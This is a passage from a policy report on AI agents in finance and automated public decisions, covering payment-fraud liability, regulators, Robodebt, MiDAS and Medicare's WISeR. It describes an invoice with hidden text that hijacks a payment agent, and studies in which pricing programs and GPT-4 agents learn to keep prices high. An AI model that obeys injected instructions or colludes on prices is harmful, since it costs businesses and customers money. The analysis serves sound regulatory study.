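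*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security institute RUSI, gives the example of a very small business that lets an agent pay its regular bills when they are under £1,000. A fraudster sends the business a false invoice by email, with hidden text instructing the agent to pay into a different bank account. Suppose the invoice is for £900.

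| Stage | What happens | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The owner authorises the agent to settle routine invoices below £1,000 | Consent: whether this covers new bank details or only known suppliers at verified accounts |
| Reading the invoice | The agent treats the hidden text as an instruction | Error: whether the owner or the developer should answer for it |
| Order to the bank | The agent orders the payment | Identity: whether the bank can tell that an agent is acting, for whom and with what authority |
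| Settlement | The bank sends £900 to the fraudster | Error: who should have noticed that the account was new |
| Refund claim | The real supplier asks for its money, and the owner asks the bank for a refund | Fraud liability: whether the owner authorised the payment, and whom the fraudster deceived |

British law offers the owner two routes to a refund. The first is the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which require a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. Payment Expert (2026) observes that these rules require explicit consent and were not written with autonomous systems in mind. RUSI adds that a customer can consent in advance, without approving each transaction, so an agent's payment is not automatically unauthorised. The difficulty is deciding how far the advance consent extends. The bank can argue that the owner knowingly authorised the agent to pay invoices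 and that the disputed payment was for an invoice.

The second route covers customers whom a fraudster has tricked into authorising a payment. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses tricked in this way. But the rules define the scam as one in which the fraudster sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software. The owner could therefore be refused a refund under both routes, because the payment counts as authorised but no customer was deceived.

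If the owner had read the invoice and typed in the false bank details, the second route would probably apply, and it would be odd if the business had less protection because it used an agent. But a bank that always had to refund would be insuring every customer's choice of agent, including badly designed ones, and the developer would have less reason to make its product resist hidden instructions. A fair rule would probably require the bank to refund the customer first and let it recover some of the money from the developer. If the agent had misread £90 as £900, with no fraudster involved, the second route would not apply.

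Similar gaps affect ordinary shopping. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, considers a customer who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month without authorising any particular purchase. The firm says it is unclear whether the customer, the developer, the payment company or the shop would bear a loss. It suggests that regulators may split authorisation into stages, starting with the customer's permission to act within specified bounds. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act lets buyers claim against their credit provider for a seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation. The consumer group Which? warns that if an agent stands between the buyer and the seller, the provider may argue that the required chain linking buyer, provider and seller is broken.

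Better identification would solve part of this problem. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review calls for agents to have a verifiable identity and for consumers to be able to grant them limited, revocable authority. Britain does not yet define agent identity, and the review warns that companies may develop incompatible standards. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, which would have to operate like fiduciaries (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). But an identity check would not have prevented the £900 loss, because the agent's identity was genuine.

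A Knight-style limit would not have stopped the false payment either, because the £1,000 cap only keeps each loss small and this payment was below it. A better safeguard would be a rule in the payment tool that lets the agent pay only accounts the owner has already verified, which is the "tool fencing" that Safin and Balta recommend. If the business pays 200 invoices a month and four have new bank details, the owner has to check four payments instead of 200.

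Attackers can also hijack agents inside financial firms. After the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, Futurism reported that the exchange had described the hijacking of an AI tool in its own investigation. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the attackers' other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes attackers stronger, but it is still a reason to restrict what a firm's own tools can access.

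### What the regulators said in autumn 2026

The FCA set out its expectations for agentic AI on 24 November. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, places the dividing line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. Once it moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the firm behind it must work out which of these activities need authorisation. The line is less clear in practice because the activities listed by Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, include financial advice and financial promotions, which an agent can provide without moving money.

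The FCA also warned that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it from regulation, because Parliament sets the boundary. Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. A company could cross the boundary with a software update that lets its budgeting assistant switch a customer's savings account. The FCA sensibly intends to keep assessing how such services change, but this depends on companies telling it what they have changed.

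Even when another company supplies a system, firms that are already authorised must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates and which controls will manage those risks in real time and under stress. They should also prepare for customers who use their own agents. According to Albu, a firm needs a way to establish whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do.

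On payments, the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept instructions from an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. That leaves banks to work out who pays for the false invoice. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports that a group of global banks warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. The FCA and the Treasury are considering whether payment rules need to change for agents, according to The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*.

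UK Finance (2025), the banking industry's trade body, opposed premature regulation and wanted any intervention to target "specific points of genuine uncertainty". The refund gap is one such point, because two existing rules were written for human decisions and neither clearly covers an agent that a fraudster has deceived. A short amendment defining who counts as deceived would help customers and banks without restricting the technology.

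The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October on personal agents involved four regulators, and an example from Ashurst, a law firm, shows why. If a payment agent commits fraud using personal data on a streaming service, the case could concern the regulators of finance, data protection, communications and competition. On 16 November the four wrote to ministers about what they expect of companies that launch personal agents (DRCF (2026)). In the letter, quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore (2026)), they complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Without early engagement, regulators may not know that a launch is coming, and general duties are then not much use beforehand.

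The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published final guidance on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to oversee riskier uses more closely. The FSB dropped a recommendation from its June draft that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". Dropping the recommendation was a good change, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague may expect it to stop and ask when an instruction makes no sense.

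According to 葉 (2026), in *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*, a Taiwanese news report, the Financial Stability Board's final guidance introduces a principle of "least agency", under which firms give an agent only the permissions its task requires. The news report also describes a large international bank whose agentic system monitors more than 80 million transaction signals a day. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, though that comparison can't separate the system's effect from other changes at the bank.

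The same example shows why the FSB asks for triggers rather than approval of everything. If reviewing each signal took ten seconds, the bank would need about 28,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. The June draft had already recognised how little human review can achieve at this scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026). If a trigger selected one signal in 10,000 and each review took five minutes, about 83 people could do the work, but they could catch only the problems that the trigger selected. A trigger based on new bank details would have caught the false invoice payment, while one based on the amount would have missed it.

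The FSB leaves firms to choose their own triggers. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a set of slides on the June draft, describes the practices as a reference for boards and senior managers and says the FSB does not intend to set an international standard. A bank could follow the guidance in good faith and still set its triggers in the wrong place.

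### Stopping an agent halfway

When a trigger or a limit stops an agent, somebody has to deal with any open positions or unfinished transactions. Disconnecting Knight's router would have ended the orders but not the positions it had already built up. Similarly, a customer's agent could sell an investment fund and convert the money into euros, only for the bank to block it before it pays the deposit on a house in Spain. The customer would then have no investment and no house, and would be exposed to the exchange rate.

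DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator and a Cambridge research initiative, treats this problem as part of cyber resilience. It does not state the regulator's policy. On delegated authority, it asks whether a firm controls the intended outcomes as well as the permitted actions. In the Spanish example, the agent had permission for every step, but the customer never wanted the outcome of the first two without the third.

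The paper also treats completing unfinished work and reconciling the results as part of recovery. It defines the aim as "trusted recovery", meaning that the firm can again rely on its identities, data and transaction records, not just that the service is running. For a payment agent, the firm must therefore know which payments have gone out before restarting it. Otherwise, the agent might pay the same invoice twice. Knight's technicians made a related mistake when they changed seven healthy servers without knowing which code was at fault.

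Designers can reduce the problem by having the agent prepare all the steps first and commit them together, or by putting the irreversible step last. Neither method always works, because the agent may not control when a fund pays out. A safety case for such an agent should therefore include a claim that it can stop safely at every step, supported by tests that interrupt it at each one.

### Checking models and arguing for systems

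Banks already control their models through a formal method called model risk management. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which both supervise American banks, issued influential guidance on it in 2011. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its own principles, SS1/23, since May 2024, mainly to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

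Under this method, a bank keeps an inventory of its models that records each one's purpose and owner. Before a model goes into use, validators check whether its theory and data are sound. Once it is in use, they compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2 per cent of borrowers would default and 3 per cent did, the validators look for the reason. They must be independent of the people who built the model and have enough standing to get it changed. The American guidance calls this "effective challenge".

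This method is hard to apply to agents. The 2011 guidance defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, but an agent produces actions. Validators can compare a forecast default rate with the real one, but they have no forecast to check when an agent chooses one of forty possible suppliers. The British principles fit agents somewhat better because they also cover qualitative outputs.

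Suppliers' updates are a problem here too. Both sets of guidance expect banks to cover models they buy and to reassess them after a significant change. But if validation takes six weeks and the supplier changes the model every four, the bank will always be running a version it has not finished validating. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools, which a bank's own staff can alter in an afternoon without changing the model.

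A safety case would handle some of this better because its top claim concerns a whole system in a particular use. A validator could have approved every pricing model at Knight without looking at its router, SMARS, because the router made no estimates. A safety case for SMARS would have had to cover the installation of new code, the account limit and the response of staff. However, independent challenge is well established in banking, whereas the reviewers of a safety case sometimes work closely with its writers. The obvious solution is for a bank's validators to challenge each agent's safety case as independently as they examine a credit model.

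The inventory is worth keeping anyway, because a safety case for one agent would not show that eleven others in the same bank depend on the same supplier. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises financial firms to maintain a central list of all their AI, and the FSB's final guidance, as 葉 describes it, calls for a unique identifier for every agent.

### Agents that learn to keep prices high

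Every method so far examines one firm's system. Economists have run experiments in which several systems together harm customers, even though each behaves as its owner intended.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program could choose from 15 prices and received the previous round's prices as input. It tried different prices, recorded the profit from each and gradually favoured the most profitable. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

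The researchers measured the outcome as a share of the distance between competition and monopoly:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The programs typically gained between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring over competition. If each seller would earn £100 under competition and £150 under a monopoly, a gain of 85 per cent means that each earned £142.50. The gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

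High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to the high level over the next few rounds. The programs had therefore learned to make undercutting unprofitable, using the same kind of punishment that price-fixing cartels use to discipline their members.

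The programs took an average of about 850,000 rounds to learn this. At one price change a day, that would take more than 2,300 years, so such programs would have to learn in simulation or in a very fast market. Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of agents based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for 300 rounds. The agents received the recent price history and could write notes for their own later use. They soon settled on prices well above the competitive level.

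Prices depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Both versions told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first warned against actions that undermine profitability, and prices came close to the monopoly level. The second pointed out that undercutting a rival usually sells more, and prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Agents given the first version also wrote more often in their plans about avoiding price wars. A company could therefore raise its customers' prices through an instruction that would not concern its lawyers.

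In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied learning programs that traded with private information about an asset's value. Such traders earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously, because heavy trading moves the price and reveals the information. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade cautiously. In some market conditions, they did so by punishing a rival that traded too heavily. In others, a program that lost money on a heavy trade through bad luck stopped trading heavily, and because all the programs learned in the same way, they all ended up trading cautiously.

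These simulations have a few sellers or traders and stable rules, so they do not show how often collusion happens in real markets. A new competitor, or customers whose agents compare every price, could break the pattern. But the simulations do show that collusion can arise without anyone intending it. This is a difficulty for competition law, which mostly prohibits agreements between firms, because the simulations involved no agreement.

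### What firm-by-firm approval misses

A bank that tested its pricing agent against a fixed set of competitors' prices would never see this behaviour, because fixed prices cannot respond to a cut. The bank could test the agent against copies of itself and other widely used models, and compare the resulting prices with the competitive level, but it could not test the agent against its rivals' agents. A regulator could arrange that. The FCA could do so in its AI Lab, which helps firms test agentic products, or in the Agentic Policy Sprint it plans for firms, technology providers and policymakers.

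Agents can also cause damage without responding to each other. Suppose 40 investment firms each have an agent that may sell up to £50 million of bonds in an hour. A supervisor who examined each firm separately might reasonably accept that limit. But if all 40 agents use the same language model and it misreads a headline, they could sell £2 billion within the hour without any of them exceeding its limit. Knight's fault affected one firm, whose own controls could have contained it, but no single firm's controls would contain a sell-off across all 40.

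The DFSA paper warns that using diverse direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same underlying models and infrastructure. It also warns that defensive measures that protect one institution can worsen disruption when many institutions take them together. For example, if every bank blocked agents' payments at the first sign of a shared fault, customers across the country would be unable to pay their bills.

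Stock exchanges have a partial defence because they can pause trading in a share whose price moves too fast, but there is no such pause for household savings. If a million of a bank's customers, with £10,000 each, used the same personal agent, and it moved their deposits after a false rumour about the bank, £10 billion could leave in minutes. The bank could fail even if the agent's maker was authorised and every customer had given valid consent.

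A supervisor would need to know which model each agent uses and how much money the agent can move to see such a risk in advance. The inventories that the FSB's guidance encourages would supply much of this information if firms reported them in a common format. The FCA wants to become an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to analyse firms' activities and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. This could help it spot many firms' agents moving in the same direction, if its own system does not depend on the model that caused the problem.

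## Automated decisions on benefits and medical coverage

Banks that let agents move money answer to a regulator, but a government department that automates benefit decisions often interprets the rules, runs the system and collects the debts itself. People it treats wrongly therefore depend on tribunals and courts. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system both used conventional automation to accuse people of fraud or of owing money, with little or no human checking. In the United States, Medicare now has contractors use AI to screen requests for treatment. Only a clinician may refuse a request, and how well this protects patients depends on the clinician's ability to notice when the AI is wrong.

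### How averaging created a debt

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight and reduces it as the person's income in that fortnight rises. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no AI, looked for people who had under-reported their earnings. It took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, usually for a whole year, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

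Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits and earns nothing. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. The table uses an invented benefit of A$550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

| For the 13 fortnights on benefit | True record | Averaged record |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
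| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$550 | A$550 |
| Total debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The person reported everything truthfully and owes nothing. If they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, the same calculation would have found a real debt. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but people on unemployment benefit have often just lost a job or work irregular hours, so the method was least reliable for the people it was used to check.

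Before Robodebt, compliance officers could investigate a mismatch by asking the employer for payslips. The scheme passed that work to recipients, who got a letter asking them to explain the difference. If they did not reply or could not find payslips from years earlier, the scheme used the averaged figure. This reversed the burden of proof, because Australian law requires the department to establish that a debt exists. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, some people could not answer because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

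The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, or roughly A$4,000 each. Some recipients went without food, and some took their own lives.

### Advice that did not stop the scheme

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that in late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income did not fit the Social Security Act, which requires income to be worked out for each fortnight. Ministers nevertheless approved a proposal in 2015 which stated that no change in the law was necessary. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised.

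Tribunal members also ruled against averaging in many individual cases, but each ruling cancelled or reduced only one person's debt, and the department neither appealed to a court nor changed its method. Individual appeals, a form of retrospective review, can correct a faulty method only if someone with authority over it acts on the losses. The government stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019, three years after heavy public criticism began. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

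Compensation took much longer. In November 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. After the Royal Commission's report, the claimants' lawyers appealed for more. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the second settlement at A$548.5 million including costs, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of this, an average of A$3,800, and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in all. That total exceeds the debts the scheme raised. People had to register by a deadline to be paid, so the settlement, like the scheme, disadvantaged those who don't answer official letters.

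### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) searched unemployment claims for signs of fraud and, in most cases, also determined the outcome.

When an employer's records disagreed with a claim, MiDAS could spread a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within about ten days, or the answers did not satisfy its rules, the system issued a fraud finding. The claimant then had to repay the benefit, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the benefit. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

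Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* suggest that a fault in importing data also left MiDAS without much of the information it needed, so it often accused people of fraud on incomplete evidence. Fraud also requires intent, which neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire can establish.

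The system flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found a 93 per cent error rate, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The University of Michigan (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The agency had little financial reason to look for the fault, because its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

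A trade union and other plaintiffs settled a federal lawsuit in 2017. In the main state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that Michigan had taken their property without due process. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could recover damages, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million. The settlement excluded some of the wrongly accused, depending on when the state first took their money (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave it final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the case began. By then the state had acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

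### Who decides under WISeR

Medicare's pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, has the human check that MiDAS lacked. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and covers treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors in traditional Medicare seldom needed advance permission for such treatments. Under the pilot, they can either ask one of six private contractors for approval first or treat the patient and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays.

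*Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal of a request for advance approval, but lets software approve requests by itself. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with another clinician. If the doctor provides the service anyway and Medicare refuses to pay, the ordinary right of appeal applies.

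GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office, concludes that the pilot gives the contractors decision-making authority, because Medicare's ordinary claims processors must follow their determinations. It also finds that CMS should have submitted the notice establishing the pilot to Congress before it took effect. CMS's parent department disagreed, saying the notice was guidance.

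### Paying the contractor for a refusal

Medicare pays its ordinary claims processors for the cost of their reviews. WISeR's contractors receive a share of the money that Medicare saves. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* gives the elements of the calculation for an advance request:

payment = average cost of the treatment × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment.

The discount accounts for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 on average, the discount is 3 per cent and the contractor's rate is 15 per cent (an invented figure). The contractor then earns $145.50 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval.

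CMS relies on several safeguards against needless refusals. It audits decisions, pays the contractor only once per patient and treatment however often the doctor resubmits, and withholds or recovers the payment if the refusal is overturned. It can also suspend payment or remove a contractor. But EFF, a digital-rights group, sued the agency and obtained records showing that a low quality score reduces payment by only 5 to 10 per cent. In the example, a contractor with the worst score would still receive about $131 for each refusal.

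Recovering payments from contractors is therefore the more important deterrent, and it works only when someone contests the refusal. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed only about 12 per cent of refusals by private Medicare Advantage plans, according to federal data, although more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. Resubmitting a request under WISeR is easier than appealing and can be done any number of times, so its contractors may lose payment more often. Still, a contractor profits from a wrong refusal whenever the doctor gives up, and doctors with few administrative staff will give up soonest.

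### What the first months showed

Use of the targeted treatments fell quickly. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA* that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that use of untargeted services did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall. The data include patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

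The study's lead author, Hannah Neprash, says it cannot yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also cannot distinguish care that was refused from care that doctors never requested. Having a clinician review every refusal would not help patients whose doctors have stopped making requests.

The program was poorly run at first. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports on letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Arizona's had sent no decision letters at all. Washington's, Virtix, showed "denial patterns that raise questions". The contractors that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarises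 about 1,000 pages of the agency's records. By EFF's account, they show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate is a good reason for an audit, but it does not prove that the refusals were wrong, since the government chose these treatments because it suspected overuse, and early requests may have lacked documents.

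Some refusals look like machine errors. In KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), an Oklahoma radiologist says he recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal cited numbness. An Arizona doctor asked to inject a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. The contractors say that humans make the final decisions, and the head of Oklahoma's contractor, Humata, had not heard of any AI fabrications. If a clinician did review those two refusals, they missed errors that were obvious from the requests.

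Congress has not settled the pilot's future. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, and the temporary spending law that keeps the programme going expires on 11 December.

### When only a human may refuse

The asymmetric rule makes sense when a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. In WISeR, a doctor has already recommended the treatment, so a wrong approval usually wastes money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain. With Doctronic's prescriptions, however, the approval most needs a check because it puts a drug in the patient's hands. For debts and fraud, a machine could safely close a case, but a person should have to approve any accusation.

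Speeding up approvals also changes the mix of requests that reach the reviewer. Humata's chief executive told KFF Health News that the company's system gives an "immediate yes" in 88 per cent of cases where the clinical data support approval. Suppose a contractor receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 meet Medicare's criteria, and the software never approves one that doesn't. It approves 792 of the 900 at once. The reviewer gets the other 108 along with the 100 that fail the criteria, and would be wrong about more than half of them if they assumed that a request without an immediate approval should be denied.

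Delay can have the same effect as a refusal. The patient goes without treatment while a request waits, but the rule does not apply because nobody has refused anything. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. A better rule would require automatic approval if no clinician had refused the request by the deadline, at least for treatments where a wrong approval is unlikely to injure the patient. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would approve everything until its software was ready, so the agency has already had to consider something similar.

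### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Many governments require human oversight of automated decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and finds that most assume people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, which they cannot. Reviewers tend to defer to wrong recommendations, and when they do overrule a system, they often make the result worse. Green also argues that a nominal human check makes a faulty system easier to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility, much as Elish describes in the case of pilots. He wants agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

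Recent experiments mostly support his first objection.

| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues (2025) | 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice; for half the doctors, three cases contained planted errors | Average score of 73 per cent with the errors and 85 per cent without |
| European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) | 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations | They followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one |
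| Beck and colleagues (2025) | 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an image-labelling task | Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions |
| Shaw and Nave (2026) | 1,372 people in three experiments solved reasoning puzzles, some with a chatbot that was secretly set to be right or wrong | In the first experiment, accuracy rose 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell 15 when it was wrong |

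None of these experiments involved benefit officers or Medicare's reviewers, and their planted errors were more frequent than most real ones. The results probably overstate how well people catch real errors, because rare faults are harder to notice. The doctors' result is the most worrying for WISeR because the doctors were misled despite their medical knowledge and about 20 hours of training in using AI.

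In 2017 Michigan finished a larger review of its fraud findings, which produced rare data on real decisions made with and without staff. About 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. Some of the difference may be because the two groups contained different kinds of case. Staff may have prevented many false accusations, but nearly half of the findings they were involved in were still wrong.

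The evidence suggests that review is more useful when reviewers have information that the system did not have or did not use, such as payslips or the doctor's own notes. It also suggests that reviewers should record a view before they see the recommendation, because it is hard to judge a case afresh after seeing an answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that interfaces of this kind reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. Overruling the system should also take no more effort than agreeing with it, because Beck and colleagues' result implies that a reviewer who can refuse with one click but must write a paragraph to approve will refuse too often.

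Of the conditions for human review, organisations are least likely to meet the need for enough time. In 2016 Robodebt went from about 20,000 checks a year to about 20,000 a week. Spending half an hour on each would have required about 270 full-time reviewers, and paying them would have used up much of the saving that justified the scheme. A department that cannot afford enough reviewers should issue fewer notices.

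It should also measure the reviewers. Planting wrong cases in their queue, as Doctronic could do with its doctors, would give a direct estimate of *c*, the share of errors they catch. Shaw and Nave found that payment for correct answers and immediate feedback improved performance without removing the effect, so the planted cases would also be useful for training.

### A safety case for a debt notice

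Safety cases were developed for hazards such as explosions and crashes, but the method can also cover harms other than physical injury. A false debt can leave someone unable to pay rent or damage their health, and a developer can log it as a hazard. Illegality is harder to include because the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test considers the cost of reducing a risk, and a department cannot argue that obeying the Social Security Act would have cost too much. The safety case therefore needs a yes-or-no claim that the decision method is lawful and separate claims about how often the system misapplies it.

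The top claim in a safety case for a Robodebt-style notice might be that the department sends it only to people who legally owe the stated sum and recovers the money without avoidable harm.

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | What Robodebt had |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method breaks the law | The calculation follows the Act for every fortnight | A final opinion from independent counsel, and a record of every tribunal ruling | Internal advice to the contrary, and later rulings against the method |
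| The sum is too high | At most 1 notice in 100 overstates the debt | A random sample recalculated from payslips or bank records | An averaged figure |
| The person does not reply | No debt rests on silence | Response rates, and a rule that staff obtain the missing records | A debt based on the average |
| Recovery harms a vulnerable person | Staff identify people at risk before asking for money | Checks that warnings on file are current and that staff act on them | Warnings that were applied inconsistently and often lapsed |
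| A known fault continues | A lost appeal triggers a review of the method | A log of losses, with power to suspend notices | Years of adverse rulings without a change |

Testing the second claim would have exposed the flawed arithmetic with little work. If even one notice in five was wrong, a random sample of 20 would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of containing no error. To support the limit of 1 in 100 under the 3/*n* rule, the department would have needed about 300 correct notices in a row. Both samples were small compared with 20,000 checks a week. The first claim would have required a named official to produce a legal opinion, and the 2014 advice was a defeater for that claim.

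But the department already had that advice. Officials willing to tell ministers that no new law was needed could also have left the advice out of a safety case and cited the long use of averaging as evidence that it was lawful. Cruise's staff similarly left out of their account that the car had dragged a pedestrian. To catch such an omission, an outside assessor would have needed the right to read all the legal advice, including drafts, and to act on it, the power to stop the notices.

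The table also would not settle whether the scheme was fair. Suppose 90 per cent of recipients have steady earnings and an error rate of 0.2 per cent, while the other 10 per cent do casual work and have an error rate of 8 per cent. The overall rate is 0.98 per cent, which meets the limit, although a casual worker is 40 times as likely to receive a false debt. A separate limit for each group would reveal that difference, but somebody has to choose the groups and decide how large a gap to accept. Even a perfectly accurate and lawful system could pursue ten-year-old debts from people who cannot pay them, and elected politicians should decide whether it does.

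The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated government decisions, including for fairness and bias. It also recommended that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Publishing the rules would have helped most with Robodebt, because anyone who had worked for only half a year could have checked the calculation against their own payslips.

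## General AI rules applied to agents: the EU and Singapore

Australia's Royal Commission wanted outside scrutiny of automated government decisions. The European Union's AI Act goes much further, setting common rules for risky AI in the public and private sectors. It classifies systems mainly by their purpose, which suits a program built to score loan applicants, but an office agent that can attempt almost any written request is much harder to classify. Singapore's voluntary guidance, written specifically for agents, focuses on what an agent can do.

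### Purpose, provider and deployer

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The Act places most duties on the provider.

The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, policing and access to essential services such as credit and public benefits. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions,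 sales material and technical documents.

Cars and aircraft are mostly outside these rules because their own sectors' laws will incorporate the requirements. Robodebt's averaging would probably be outside them too. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and Robodebt followed a formula that officials had written.

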